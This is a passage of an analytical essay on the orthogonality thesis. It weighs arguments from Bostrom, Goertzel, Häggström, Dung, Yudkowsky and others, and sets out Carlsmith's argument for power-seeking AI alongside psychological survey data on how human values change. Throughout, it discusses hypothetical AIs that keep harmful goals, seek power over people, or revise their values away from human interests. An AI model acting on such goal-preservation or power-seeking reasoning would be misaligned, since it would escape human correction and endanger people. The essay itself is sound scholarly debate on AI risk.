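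This is a fair challenge, but one of their own examples suggests an answer. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks about much more than the soldier does, but she is still trying to win the war. Perhaps she should also wonder whether the war is worth winning, but she doesn't have to in order to be good at winning it. So stepping back from a task and giving up a final goal are different abilities, and having the first doesn't obviously bring the second.

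Häggström replies that the argument for AI risk can use instrumental intelligence throughout. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, including that killing everyone would be bad, but it would not necessarily come to believe this. Greater intelligence makes some things harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine would be right that killing everyone isn't bad, so long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine could see that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to care.

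Müller and Cannon ask where a superintelligence's reflection on its goals would stop. Would it be unable to reflect, not bother to, reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but not act on the new ones? Häggström answers that it could reflect, would sometimes do so, and would act on whatever goals it ended up with, but would rarely revise them. Comparing two goals takes a standard, and until the machine has changed its goal, its only standard is the goal it already holds. A machine that wants to make paperclips would nearly always judge that goal better than the alternative, because keeping it would lead to more paperclips. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still make paperclips because, as Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the ability to reconsider a goal is not a motive to change it.

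This works for a mind with a definite final goal that it uses to judge everything else. It works less well for the man with a free Saturday and no fixed ranking of what he wants, or for a mind whose "proto-values" are still settling. Häggström suspects that people's readiness to change their goals comes from confusion about what they want and isn't a sign of greater intelligence. He also doubts that any aspect of intelligence serves no goal. One can probably model any goal-revising mind as maximising something, but Goertzel compares such models to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles astronomers used to make their model fit the planets' observed motions. The possibility claim doesn't depend on modelling every mind this way.

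Häggström allows for one large exception, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them must act on them. If all three claims are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably abandon paperclips, and most of his reasoning would fail. He is sceptical of the combination but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

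Many specialists are sympathetic to the views that the exception relies on. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings with it some reason or motivation to do it. But he argues that internalism can't support the exception. If a professor argues brilliantly that cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel, a strict internalist says that she is only using the words and isn't really judging cruelty to be wrong. The internalist doesn't deny that such a professor could exist. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine hasn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

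### One machine under two definitions

Calling the paperclip maximiser "not generally intelligent" has the same weakness. Suppose a company builds a machine that runs forty factories, has invented three new alloys, and negotiates better than any of the company's lawyers. It can also fairly summarise every argument against devoting one's existence to paperclips. Its only final goal is to make paperclips, and it never revises that goal.

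The machine is highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition but isn't a general intelligence by Goertzel's. Under either definition, it runs the same forty factories, a rival's lawyer should prepare for the negotiation in the same way, and anyone deciding whether to switch it off has the same things to worry about.

A definition of intelligence is "thick" if it includes a judgement about whether the agent's ends are reasonable, and "thin" if it doesn't. Arbital points out that defining "intelligence" to exclude a machine that can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) would not make the machine less powerful. Bostrom chose a thin definition because he wanted to know what different systems would do. He notes that a system can fail any number of tests of reasonableness and still have a strong influence on the world.

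One way to check whether the dispute is verbal is to stop using the word "intelligence". *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests "efficiency" as a better term. The thesis would then be that more or less any level of efficiency could be combined with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon already accept something very close to this, and Goertzel's concession about the rogue process suggests that he might too. Replacing the word therefore removes most of the contradiction.

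The notation from the previous section shows why. With L(x, i) for thin intelligence and G(x, g) for the final goal, a thick definition adds some further condition, A(x). Suppose the critic establishes this for some goal g:

Not ◇∃x [L(x, i) and A(x) and G(x, g)]

In words, no possible agent has that level of thin intelligence, meets the extra condition and has the goal. This is compatible with the line that the thesis needs:

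◇∃x [L(x, i) and G(x, g)]

An agent that satisfies the second line simply has to fail the extra condition.

The extra condition also has to be strong to exclude the goal of making paperclips, even under the thick definition. If it requires only the *ability* to revise final goals, a paperclip maximiser could have that ability and no motive to use it. If it requires the agent to actually revise its goals, the agent could want paperclips until then, or could start wanting them as a result of the revision. To exclude paperclips altogether, the condition has to restrict which goals are acceptable. "No general intelligence has a pointless goal" would then be true by definition, much as "no bachelor is married" is, and we would learn nothing about machines from it.

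The thin definition doesn't make the orthogonality thesis true by definition either, though *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) remarks in a footnote that treating intelligence as separable from goals endorses the thesis. Leaving goals out of the definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee that a mind with any given goal can be intelligent, just as leaving diet out of the definition of physical strength doesn't guarantee that people can be strong on any diet. Some goals, or some ways of holding them, might make a mind worse at planning and prediction.

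### What would make it more than verbal

Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Similarly, a critic who wants to use goal revision to do more than redefine intelligence would have to show that minds unable to revise their final goals are worse at something that even the thin definition counts as intelligence.

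One could test this by building two systems with the same computing power and training, and letting only one of them revise its final goals. Both would need to be free to change their subgoals, or the test would show only that inflexible planners plan badly. Researchers would then give both systems unfamiliar problems and score them on results, such as whether a bridge stands up. If the system with fixed final goals did worse, the cause might just be a fault in its design. If fixed-goal systems of many designs did worse, and the gap widened as they became more capable, that would be serious evidence against the strong form of the thesis. It would also count against the possibility claim if there were some reason to think that no design could close the gap.

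An AI that can't rewrite its goals can lose out in bargaining. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. If the maximiser changes its goal to ecosystem preservation, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. A maximiser that can't rewrite its goal therefore misses out on the heap, which is a loss even by the thin definition. The AIs that Miller and colleagues describe could suffer similar losses if they were unable to rewrite their goals.

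But the maximiser in this story gives up paperclips *because* it wants paperclips, and it is both highly intelligent and devoted to them until it accepts the offer. So the example shows that being able to revise a goal can be useful to a paperclip maximiser, not that such a machine is impossible. Häggström adds that the result depends on how the machine makes decisions. Under functional decision theory, a controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail, the offer doesn't seem to work.

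The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed a more direct link between values and ability. As Dung reports, he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral responsiveness without seriously damaging its general intelligence. This claim has the advantage that one could test it without agreeing on a definition of intelligence, but it falls well short of refuting the orthogonality thesis. Railton doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral, and the evidence comes from humans, who all have similar brains. Dung also objects that a mind could be excellent at moral reasoning without wanting to act on it. Finally, the hypothesis concerns moral responsiveness rather than goal revision, so a mind with fixed but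 kind goals might be just as intelligent.

Goertzel's claim about development is the closest to the critics' main idea. He says that children become interested in fundamentally different things as they grow, rather than just getting better at achieving what they wanted when they were two. He thinks that an AI built to go on maximising its original goals "is not going to develop". (He also expects such systems to lose out to rivals that don't care about preserving their goals.) The claim that such an AI won't develop is true by definition if "develop" just means "acquire new interests". If it means "become more capable", the claim is substantial and might be true of some minds.

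A toddler who only ever cared about stacking blocks would have no reason to learn to read. Reading would eventually help with stacking, since it opens up books on engineering, but the toddler couldn't see that. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make more paperclips, but this applies to a mind already clever enough to see the connection. A less clever mind might need other interests, or a good teacher, to get that far. So a fixed goal could do the most harm early on, before a mind can tell which skills will be useful.

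Even that wouldn't show that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible. Its designers could let it develop with varied and changing interests and give it a fixed goal later, or they could reward it for learning to read. Dung notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward its developers specify, can already make AI systems very good at pursuing quite arbitrary rewards, such as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether equally arbitrary rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

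## The view that the thesis is true but says little about real systems

Some critics accept that the orthogonality thesis is true and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but they still think the thesis is unimportant and object to how people use it. They want to know what the AI systems that people actually build will be like, and they can't learn that from a claim about which minds are possible.

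### Possible in principle

In his 2015 review, Goertzel focuses on the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. He notes that classical thermodynamics also allows, in principle, that your head could reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about this because it is extremely unlikely. Goertzel thinks some pairings of intelligence and goals may likewise be physically possible but too unlikely to worry about.

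The chicken comparison is a useful warning that something possible can still be very unlikely. But physicists know that the chicken is unlikely because their theory gives probabilities. If 100 gas molecules move independently around a box, the chance that they are all in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. Nobody has a comparable theory of the goals that future AI systems will have. So for AI, the comparison shows only that a harmful superintelligence *might* be negligibly unlikely.

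Goertzel's better argument is that people will design AI systems, teach them and put them to work, rather than choose minds at random. He recalls people at Yudkowsky's institute arguing that a random mind almost surely wouldn't care about humans, which he thinks is probably true but beside the point. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel calls AI systems our "mind children". He expects them to start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He says a superintelligence could in theory understand the universe deeply and still stubbornly pursue a psychopathic goal, but there is no rational reason to assume this is likely.

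Almost no arrangement of 10,000 bricks is a house, yet builders put up houses every day because they intend to and know how. The rarity of kind minds among possible minds would matter just as little if developers could make them as reliably. Whether they can is an engineering question, and Goertzel's worries suggest that the answer depends on who builds the system and what they design it to do. He thinks a good outcome is less likely from AI systems designed solely to predict the next word, maximise a company's profit or win a war. He also says that his own team's design, which aims at self-understanding and moral agency, doesn't guarantee safety.

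*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar argument about large language models. They learn human values along with human knowledge from human writing, so Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply to them". That doesn't affect the possibility claim, but he may well be right that a language model's values won't be arbitrary. However, human writing also contains a great deal of cruelty and deceit, so learning from it makes some values more likely than others without ruling out bad ones.

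### From possible to likely

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper calls the slide from "possible" to "likely" a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a strong claim but retreats to a more defensible one when challenged. The defensible claim here is the one about possibility. Cooper describes two stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The other is that intelligence and goals are independent, which would make unfriendly AI nearly certain because so few goals are compatible with human survival.

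Some of the wording in this literature makes it easy to mistake the thesis for a claim that intelligence and goals are independent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* first describes the thesis, roughly, as the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", but the rest of the sentence denies only that intelligence guarantees particular goals.

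The charge is harder to sustain against Bostrom. A footnote in his 2012 paper limits the thesis to logical possibility, and the paper concludes that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as scientific curiosity and benevolence. Here he denies only that such values are guaranteed. He then adds that a superintelligence that values nothing but calculating the decimals of pi is "no less possible" than a benevolent one, and "probably technically easier" to build. The claim about ease does bear on likelihood, but he presents it as a further claim, not as a consequence of the thesis.

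In *Superintelligence*, two years later, Bostrom dropped the "probably" and called the pi-calculating machine "technically a lot easier" to build. He suggested that without special effort the first superintelligence might have some such goal, and wrote that it "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals". "Could easily" could mean that nothing rules such goals out or that they are quite likely, and the argument is much more alarming if they are likely.

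*Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024) presents a recorded conversation with the philosopher Lance Bush about the argument of Bostrom's book. In the discussion that followed, Belrose said that the most straightforward reading of two of its chapters rests on a fallacious inference from possibility to probability. Goertzel objects more to Bostrom's tone. He finds no sentence in which Bostrom says that ordinary AI development would probably kill everyone, but notes that the chapter Bostrom titled "Is the default outcome doom?" argues only that doom is plausible.

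The passages quoted above contain no inference from the thesis to which goals are likely, but the 2012 paper gives no argument for its further claim that simple goals are easier to build. A reader who doubts that claim can accept the whole thesis and still expect most superintelligences to be friendly.

### What the thesis is for

Defenders mostly agree that the thesis doesn't show AI is dangerous. They use it to rebut the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good, and one possible exception is enough to refute that idea. Arbital lists two practical propositions that depend on the thesis. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that they can try and fail, and that the AI won't then automatically decide to be nice. The first gets less attention, but it means the thesis counts against guaranteed doom as much as against guaranteed safety.

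In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about alien birds who find it deeply "correct" for a nest to contain a prime number of stones. In a continuation on If Anyone Builds It, one bird is sure that any advanced species would eventually see what it was missing and correct its nests. Another bird replies that such a species might not care. Yudkowsky and Soares think people make the first bird's mistake when they assume that a superintelligence would find human values compelling. Their example is a machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes, no matter how well it would do on an ethics exam.

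Commenters disagree about whether anyone needs to be told the thesis. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* thinks no sensible person ever believed that misaligned AI was logically impossible. Another replies that many smart people start out expecting a superintelligence to be benevolent by default. *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* credits Yudkowsky's promotion of the thesis with making that belief rare in his circles. A reply on the same page calls the thesis useless because it gives no probabilities.

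The thesis counters the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but not the claim that AI will *probably* be good because its developers want it to be and know what they are doing. The phrase "by default" blurs the two claims, since it can mean "necessarily" or "unless something goes wrong".

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the thesis first among six reasons why alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what people want, is hard. But it concludes from the thesis only that we shouldn't expect intelligence to ensure alignment by itself. This means someone has to work on alignment, but it doesn't imply that the work is hard.

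### What an argument for AI risk needs

Yudkowsky once summarised his case to the economist Bryan Caplan in four steps. The first was the orthogonality thesis. The second was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and influence. The third was that AI systems might become much more capable very quickly, and the fourth was the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve.

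A commenter on Cooper's post objects that these steps show only that AI systems won't *necessarily* be aligned. Citing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the commenter says that people could in principle give cars any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals cars will really have. Another commenter points out that Yudkowsky immediately added that there were further reasons to expect the problem to be difficult. The claim that misalignment is likely has to rest on those further reasons.

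Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a fuller argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
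4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The orthogonality thesis isn't one of the listed premises. It helps with the third by removing the hope that intelligence alone will make agents aligned, but it can't show that aligned agents are *much harder* to build. The other premises need their own support, and small doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 74%. At 80% each, it would be 26%.

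Thorstad adds that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea drinking would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. For the argument to work, an AI must care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that the loss seems worth it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might want power but not seize it because of other things it cares about.

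Thorstad doubts that known training failures are bad enough to support the argument. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks that systems with much broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the titanium-cube machine could give the same answer in its ethics exam, so the reply is better evidence of what the model understands than of what a superintelligence would do.

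### The same thesis with different risks

An example shows how much the thesis leaves open. Suppose the possibility claim is certainly true and people build 1,000 highly intelligent systems. Some keep their original final goals and others revise them. A goal counts as harmful if a system pursuing it would do people great harm given the chance. The number of systems that end up with harmful goals is the number that keep a harmful goal plus the number that switch to one.

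In symbols, let v be the share of systems that revise their goals, c the share of goal-keeping systems whose goals are harmful, and b the share of goal-revising systems that end up with harmful goals. The overall harmful share is:

(1 − v)c + vb

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Systems that revise (v) | Keepers with harmful goals (c) | Revisers ending with harmful goals (b) | Harmful systems out of 1,000 |
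|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 720 + 10 = 730 |
| 90% | 80% | 1% | 80 + 9 = 89 |
| 90% | 1% | 80% | 1 + 720 = 721 |

The thesis is true in every row, so its truth doesn't determine how many systems are harmful. Neither does the critics' observation that most minds revise their goals, which holds in both of the last two rows even though one has about eight times as many harmful systems as the other.

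If goal-keeping and goal-revising systems start with the same mix of goals, revision reduces the number of harmful systems only when revisers end up with harmful goals less often than they started with them. Knowing how often minds revise their goals isn't enough to tell whether they do.

The chance of a catastrophe could be lower than these shares, because a harmful system might be too weak to do much damage, or people might catch it in time. It could also be higher, because one harmful system among many could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each system independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 63% chance of at least one harmful system among the first 100. Real systems that share a design and training data would probably not be independent, so they might all turn out well or all turn out badly.

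### Whether revising goals makes a mind safer

In his 2015 review, Goertzel lists six core tenets of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's outlook and says how far he accepts each. Surprisingly, he tends to agree with the fourth, that a human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He also partly agrees with the fifth, that its new goals will most likely have little in common with human values.

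Goertzel argues that minds outgrow stupid goals, and he expects them to outgrow friendly ones too. He disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly over the sixth tenet, that this would quite likely end the human race. He suggests that a very advanced AI that didn't care about us might go elsewhere and leave us alone. That is a reason to hope we could survive an indifferent AI, but it doesn't support the idea that revising its goals would make an AI kind.

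*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI would fix whatever *it* regarded as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may just become more dangerous. Even if developers managed to give an AI some humane goals, it might decide after brief reflection that it would rather have others. For instance, it might replace something like human curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth.

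*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes what an AI wants from what it wants to want, and predicts that both will be strange. The AI might then revise its goals as it grew more intelligent, but towards some other strange target rather than better goals. This conclusion depends on the AI's starting values. If developers gave it mostly humane ones, including a wish to become kinder, the same process of reflection could improve them.

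The second bird in the nest story allows that aliens might want to grow and add new goals, but asks why they would pick exactly the changes the birds would like. This is a good question, but chance isn't the only possible answer. An AI that revised its goals while living and working with people, as Goertzel expects, would do so under their influence, which could be good or bad. A company might reward an AI for becoming more honest, or for becoming better at selling people things they don't need.

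Cooper suggests another way intelligence could guide the revision of goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, but gave up on doing both after working out that the jobs required very different skills. More intelligent minds might notice more of these conflicts, which would narrow the range of goals they could hold. But noticing a conflict doesn't determine which goal to give up. A man who wants to be both kind and feared can resolve the conflict by giving up kindness, and a machine that wants only paperclips has no such conflict to resolve.

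Both sides therefore need to know whether revision tends to make an AI's goals better or worse for people. A critic who expects an AI to abandon paperclips has to explain why its next goal would be better for people. A defender who expects careless developers to build an AI with a harmful goal can't assume it will keep that goal, and developers who build a kind AI can't assume it will stay kind.

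## Do humans and other natural minds revise their final goals?

Critics of the paperclip maximiser usually assume that real minds revise their final goals. Nearly all the evidence comes from humans, and it is hard to interpret because adopting a new final goal can look just like forming a new belief about an old one.

### A new goal or a new belief

In Bostrom's example of a person who comes to love a child for its own sake, an older goal might explain the change. Perhaps the person wanted the experiences and social role of a parent, and nobody can fully have those without coming to love the child.

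A more cynical description is that she wanted to be happy and decided that a child would make her so. If so, the child is a means to happiness, and her attachment should weaken if the happiness doesn't arrive, as it often doesn't. *Rational transformative decision-making*, a philosophy paper on life-changing choices, cites a British survey from 1996 to 2006 in which parents' life satisfaction had fallen by the time the child was two and did not recover in the following years. Few parents respond by trying to give the child up. They may not have noticed the decline, or they may feel bound by duty, but the simplest explanation is that most of them now care about the child for its own sake.

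The same test works for other goals. We can find out whether someone wants a thing for itself by checking whether she still wants it when it no longer brings what it was supposed to bring. A mother who would refuse to swap her son for another child who would make her just as happy doesn't value him only as a source of happiness. But the test shows only what she values now, not what she valued before he was born. She may always have been disposed to love any child she had, and whether to call that disposition a final goal is partly a matter of choice.

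### Reasoning about ends

In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that people can reason their way to new final goals. He rejects the old view that they can't, which Garver's review of the book sums up in familiar maxims, such as that we deliberate only about means and that reason is the slave of the passions. On Richardson's account, people reason about their ends by making vague ones more specific and by looking for a set of ends that support one another. For example, a woman who values both her independence and her marriage may work out a more exact idea of independence that fits with being married, and come to want that instead.

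David Schmidtz offers an argument in *Choosing Ends* (1994) that should trouble even someone who thinks all reasoning is about means. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some goals can be achieved only by acquiring other final goals. For example, a student may want to find a career she can devote herself to.
2. Ordinary means-end reasoning can tell her how to achieve such a goal. She might try working in a hospital, since people who do so often come to care about medicine.
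3. If the plan works, she will care about practising medicine for its own sake.
4. So means-end reasoning can give someone a good reason to acquire a new final goal.

Her means to having a career was coming to care about medicine. This answers the possible objection that medicine itself is only a means for her, because if she still practised it only in order to have a career, she wouldn't yet have found one she was devoted to. The argument seems sound, and it describes something people often do.

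However, it doesn't show that reflection can overturn a mind's goals without relying on a goal the mind already has. The student's earlier goal gave her the reason to acquire the new one, much as the trader's desire for profit gave him a reason to become honest. Richardson's method also works by fitting several ends together, and a mind that wanted only paperclips would have just one.

Agnes Callard goes further in *Aspiration* (2018). Someone who takes a music appreciation class may be trying to value music in a way that she can't yet. Callard argues that the student's old values don't fully explain why she is there, and that part of her reason comes from the value she is still acquiring, which she grasps only dimly. If Callard is right, people can rationally move towards goals that their existing goals don't justify. But they need some inkling of the new value first, and a paperclip maximiser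 might never have one.

### What long surveys have found

Psychologists have followed people's values for years at a time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that hold across situations. Most of these psychologists use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into ten types, such as power, security and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle with compatible types side by side and conflicting types opposite. In one of his questionnaires, people rate 57 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In another, they read descriptions of fictional people and say how similar they are to each one.

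Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated items from an older questionnaire, which the researchers matched to nine of Schwartz's value types. The researchers measured stability in two ways, both on a scale where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the old order doesn't help predict the new one.

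The first measure compares people with one another, for example by checking whether Anna, who cared more about power than Bram did in 2008, still did 12 years later. Over that period the correlation averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The other measure compares the values within one person, and its average was 0.61. At least one person ranked the nine values in the same order both times, while another almost reversed the order (−0.97).

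Some of the change in these figures is noise, because people tick boxes carelessly or read a question differently on another day. The correlation between two surveys is roughly the questionnaire's reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's real values. In the Dutch data, the average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. If hardly anyone's values really changed in the first year, 0.53 is roughly the questionnaire's reliability, and the true 12-year correlation is about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

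That is probably too high, since some people's values change within a year. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, cites an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks in earlier research. Using that as the reliability gives 0.59, though the questionnaires differ. Either way, people's values are more stable than the raw figure suggests. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, found correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 over successive four-year periods among 270 people who were in their twenties at the start.

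Not all the change is noise, though. *The structure of intraindividual value change* draws on four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly too, and conflicting ones fell, a pattern that random answers wouldn't produce.

Correlations also miss changes that everyone shares equally, because these leave people in the same order. So Leijen and colleagues also looked at averages. In their model, the youngest generation began 0.98 points above the oldest in the importance they gave to an exciting life, and closed about two-thirds of that gap in 12 years. They also came to value power less and security, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) more. The study included only 106 people from this generation, but older generations changed in some of the same ways, more slowly. The average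 importance of hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change in any generation.

The researchers included only people who had answered every survey, about a quarter of the original panel, who may be unusually steady. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people from the same panel and still found that values changed faster in younger adults, though some change continued into late adulthood. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed 1,209 peace activists in Germany for 18 years and also used a national sample of 19,566 people covering 26 years. All the values they measured changed up to the age of 40.

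In both German groups, people came to care more about others and less about their own success as they grew older. This fits the hope that minds revise their goals for the better, but the finding isn't universal. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a three-year survey in New Zealand in which caring for others became slightly less important on average.

### Parents and migrants

Having a child or moving to another country seem likely to change people's final goals if anything does, but the evidence on parents is mixed. In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Caroline Wehner and her colleagues compared 248 parents with 294 people in childless relationships. They asked about goals in six broad areas of life, including achievement, power and intimacy, and found high stability and little average change. Mothers cared less about status than other women did,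 but PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* reports that this difference existed before their first child was born.

Other studies did find changes. Lönnqvist and colleagues reported in 2018 that new mothers shifted towards conservation values, which include security and tradition. *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers* (McHugh, 2016) found that some values rose and others fell after the birth, while their overall structure stayed the same.

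Moving abroad seems to have a clearer effect. *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2013) covers police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives early on, presumably because they had chosen those lives to fit their values. The migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, showed the clearest later adjustment in their values.

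Even among migrants, it is difficult to separate goals from beliefs. Goodwin, Polek and Bardi (2012), in *Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs*, surveyed 172 Polish migrants three times at nine-month intervals. Depending on the value, earlier beliefs predicted later values or earlier values predicted later beliefs. A migrant who comes to think that strangers are trustworthy may start to rate security as less important. She could have stopped caring about being safe, or she could just feel safe enough to think about other things.

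A questionnaire can't show whether people revise their final goals, because it records how important a value is to them, not whether they want it for its own sake. "Social recognition" might be a final goal for an actor and a way of finding customers for a plumber. Researchers also often score each value relative to a person's average, so someone's score for excitement can fall because her score for family has risen, even if she likes excitement as much as ever.

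Questionnaires can miss large changes too. Suppose a father rated "family security" 7 before his daughter was born and still rates it 7 two years later, though he would now risk his life for her. One could call this a new final goal, or an old goal of protecting his family that now covers one more person. The surveys are good evidence that adults change their priorities among a familiar set of values, mostly when young, but much weaker evidence that people often discard a final goal altogether, as the critics expect a machine to discard its goal of making paperclips.

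### Are more intelligent animals kinder?

Goertzel looks beyond humans for evidence that intelligence and values go together. He says that mammals are more generally intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to have more compassion and warmth. He adds that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because our greater intelligence lets us empathise with beings unlike ourselves.

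Shared ancestry could explain much of this pattern. Mammals feed their young milk, and a mother who didn't care about her offspring would leave few descendants. Dogs, dolphins and humans all inherited this way of life from common ancestors, along with much of their brain design, so they aren't independent examples of intelligence producing kindness. Bostrom wouldn't be very surprised if an alien that had evolved wanted to protect its offspring, or if a social one felt loyalty to its group, but he says an artificial mind need not care about such things.

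Octopuses, which became intelligent by another route, are good at solving puzzles, but they mostly live alone and aren't known for their warmth. That fits the ancestry explanation better than Goertzel's, though one kind of animal isn't enough to settle the question. Goertzel may still be right that it takes intelligence to understand the feelings of a very different creature, but a con man also needs to understand people's feelings to rob them.

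The Dutch survey allows a rough check among humans, using education as a poor stand-in for intelligence. Leijen and colleagues found that more educated people cared slightly more about benevolence (by 0.05 points) and universalism (0.09), and that the difference was larger for achievement (0.26). Education made no significant difference to how fast people's values changed, except for security. The survey therefore gives little sign that more intelligent people revise their values more.

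Natural selection produced the differences in goals between species by changing the goals of later generations. Each animal was born with roughly the goals of its parents, and individual lizards did not become more intelligent, reflect on their lives and decide to be kinder. A difference between species is therefore not an example of a mind revising its goals.

### From humans to other minds

The surveys cover thousands of people, but only within Bostrom's small cluster of human minds. Goertzel agrees that even Einstein and the village idiot have fairly similar minds compared with a mouse or a bacterium. Surveying more people therefore soon stops telling us much about minds in general.

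Statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another. If n cases have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose that, compared with the full range of possible minds, humans are so alike in how they revise their goals that r is 0.9. Then the 1,599 Dutch respondents count as about 1.1 independent minds, and so do all eight billion people on Earth together. Nobody knows the right value of r, but even if it were 0.5, all of humanity would count as only two independent minds.

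Humans prove that a generally intelligent mind can change its goals. Knowing why humans do this is more useful for predicting whether other minds will. Schwartz, whose list of causes Leijen and colleagues repeat, attributes the changes in adults to physical decline, upheavals such as war, and events such as marriage or retirement. An AI might have no equivalent of most of these, but if it worked among people and could learn from them, it might have an equivalent of the social pressures that seem to change migrants.

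Bostrom mentions two other possible causes. People often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and their goals can conflict, which gives them a reason to change some. An AI with many vague goals could well be in the same position, and human experience would then be a reasonable guide to it, though a poor guide to an AI with one precise goal.

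## Can a growing mind keep the goal it started with?

People are a poor guide to an AI with one precise goal, so it is better to ask what reasons such an AI would have to keep or change its goal as it became more intelligent. Whether the answer matters to the orthogonality thesis depends on what "combined" means in Bostrom's statement of the thesis.

### Having a goal and keeping it

When Bostrom says that intelligence and final goals can be combined almost freely, he could mean two things. On the momentary reading, there could be a mind that has a given goal and a given level of intelligence at the same time. On the lasting reading, there could be a mind that starts out with the goal while it is fairly dim and still has it after becoming highly intelligent. In the earlier notation:

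Momentary: ◇∃x [at some time, L(x, i) and G(x, g)]

Lasting: ◇∃x [x grows from a low level to level i, and G(x, g) throughout]

Suppose every AI that starts out wanting paperclips wants something else by the time it is as clever as a human engineer. The lasting reading would then be false for paperclips, but the momentary reading could still be true. Someone might build an AI that is that clever and wants paperclips from the start, or an AI that first wanted forests might switch to paperclips later.

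So goal revision threatens only the lasting reading, and only if the revision is unavoidable. If even one growing mind kept its goal, the lasting reading would be true of that goal.

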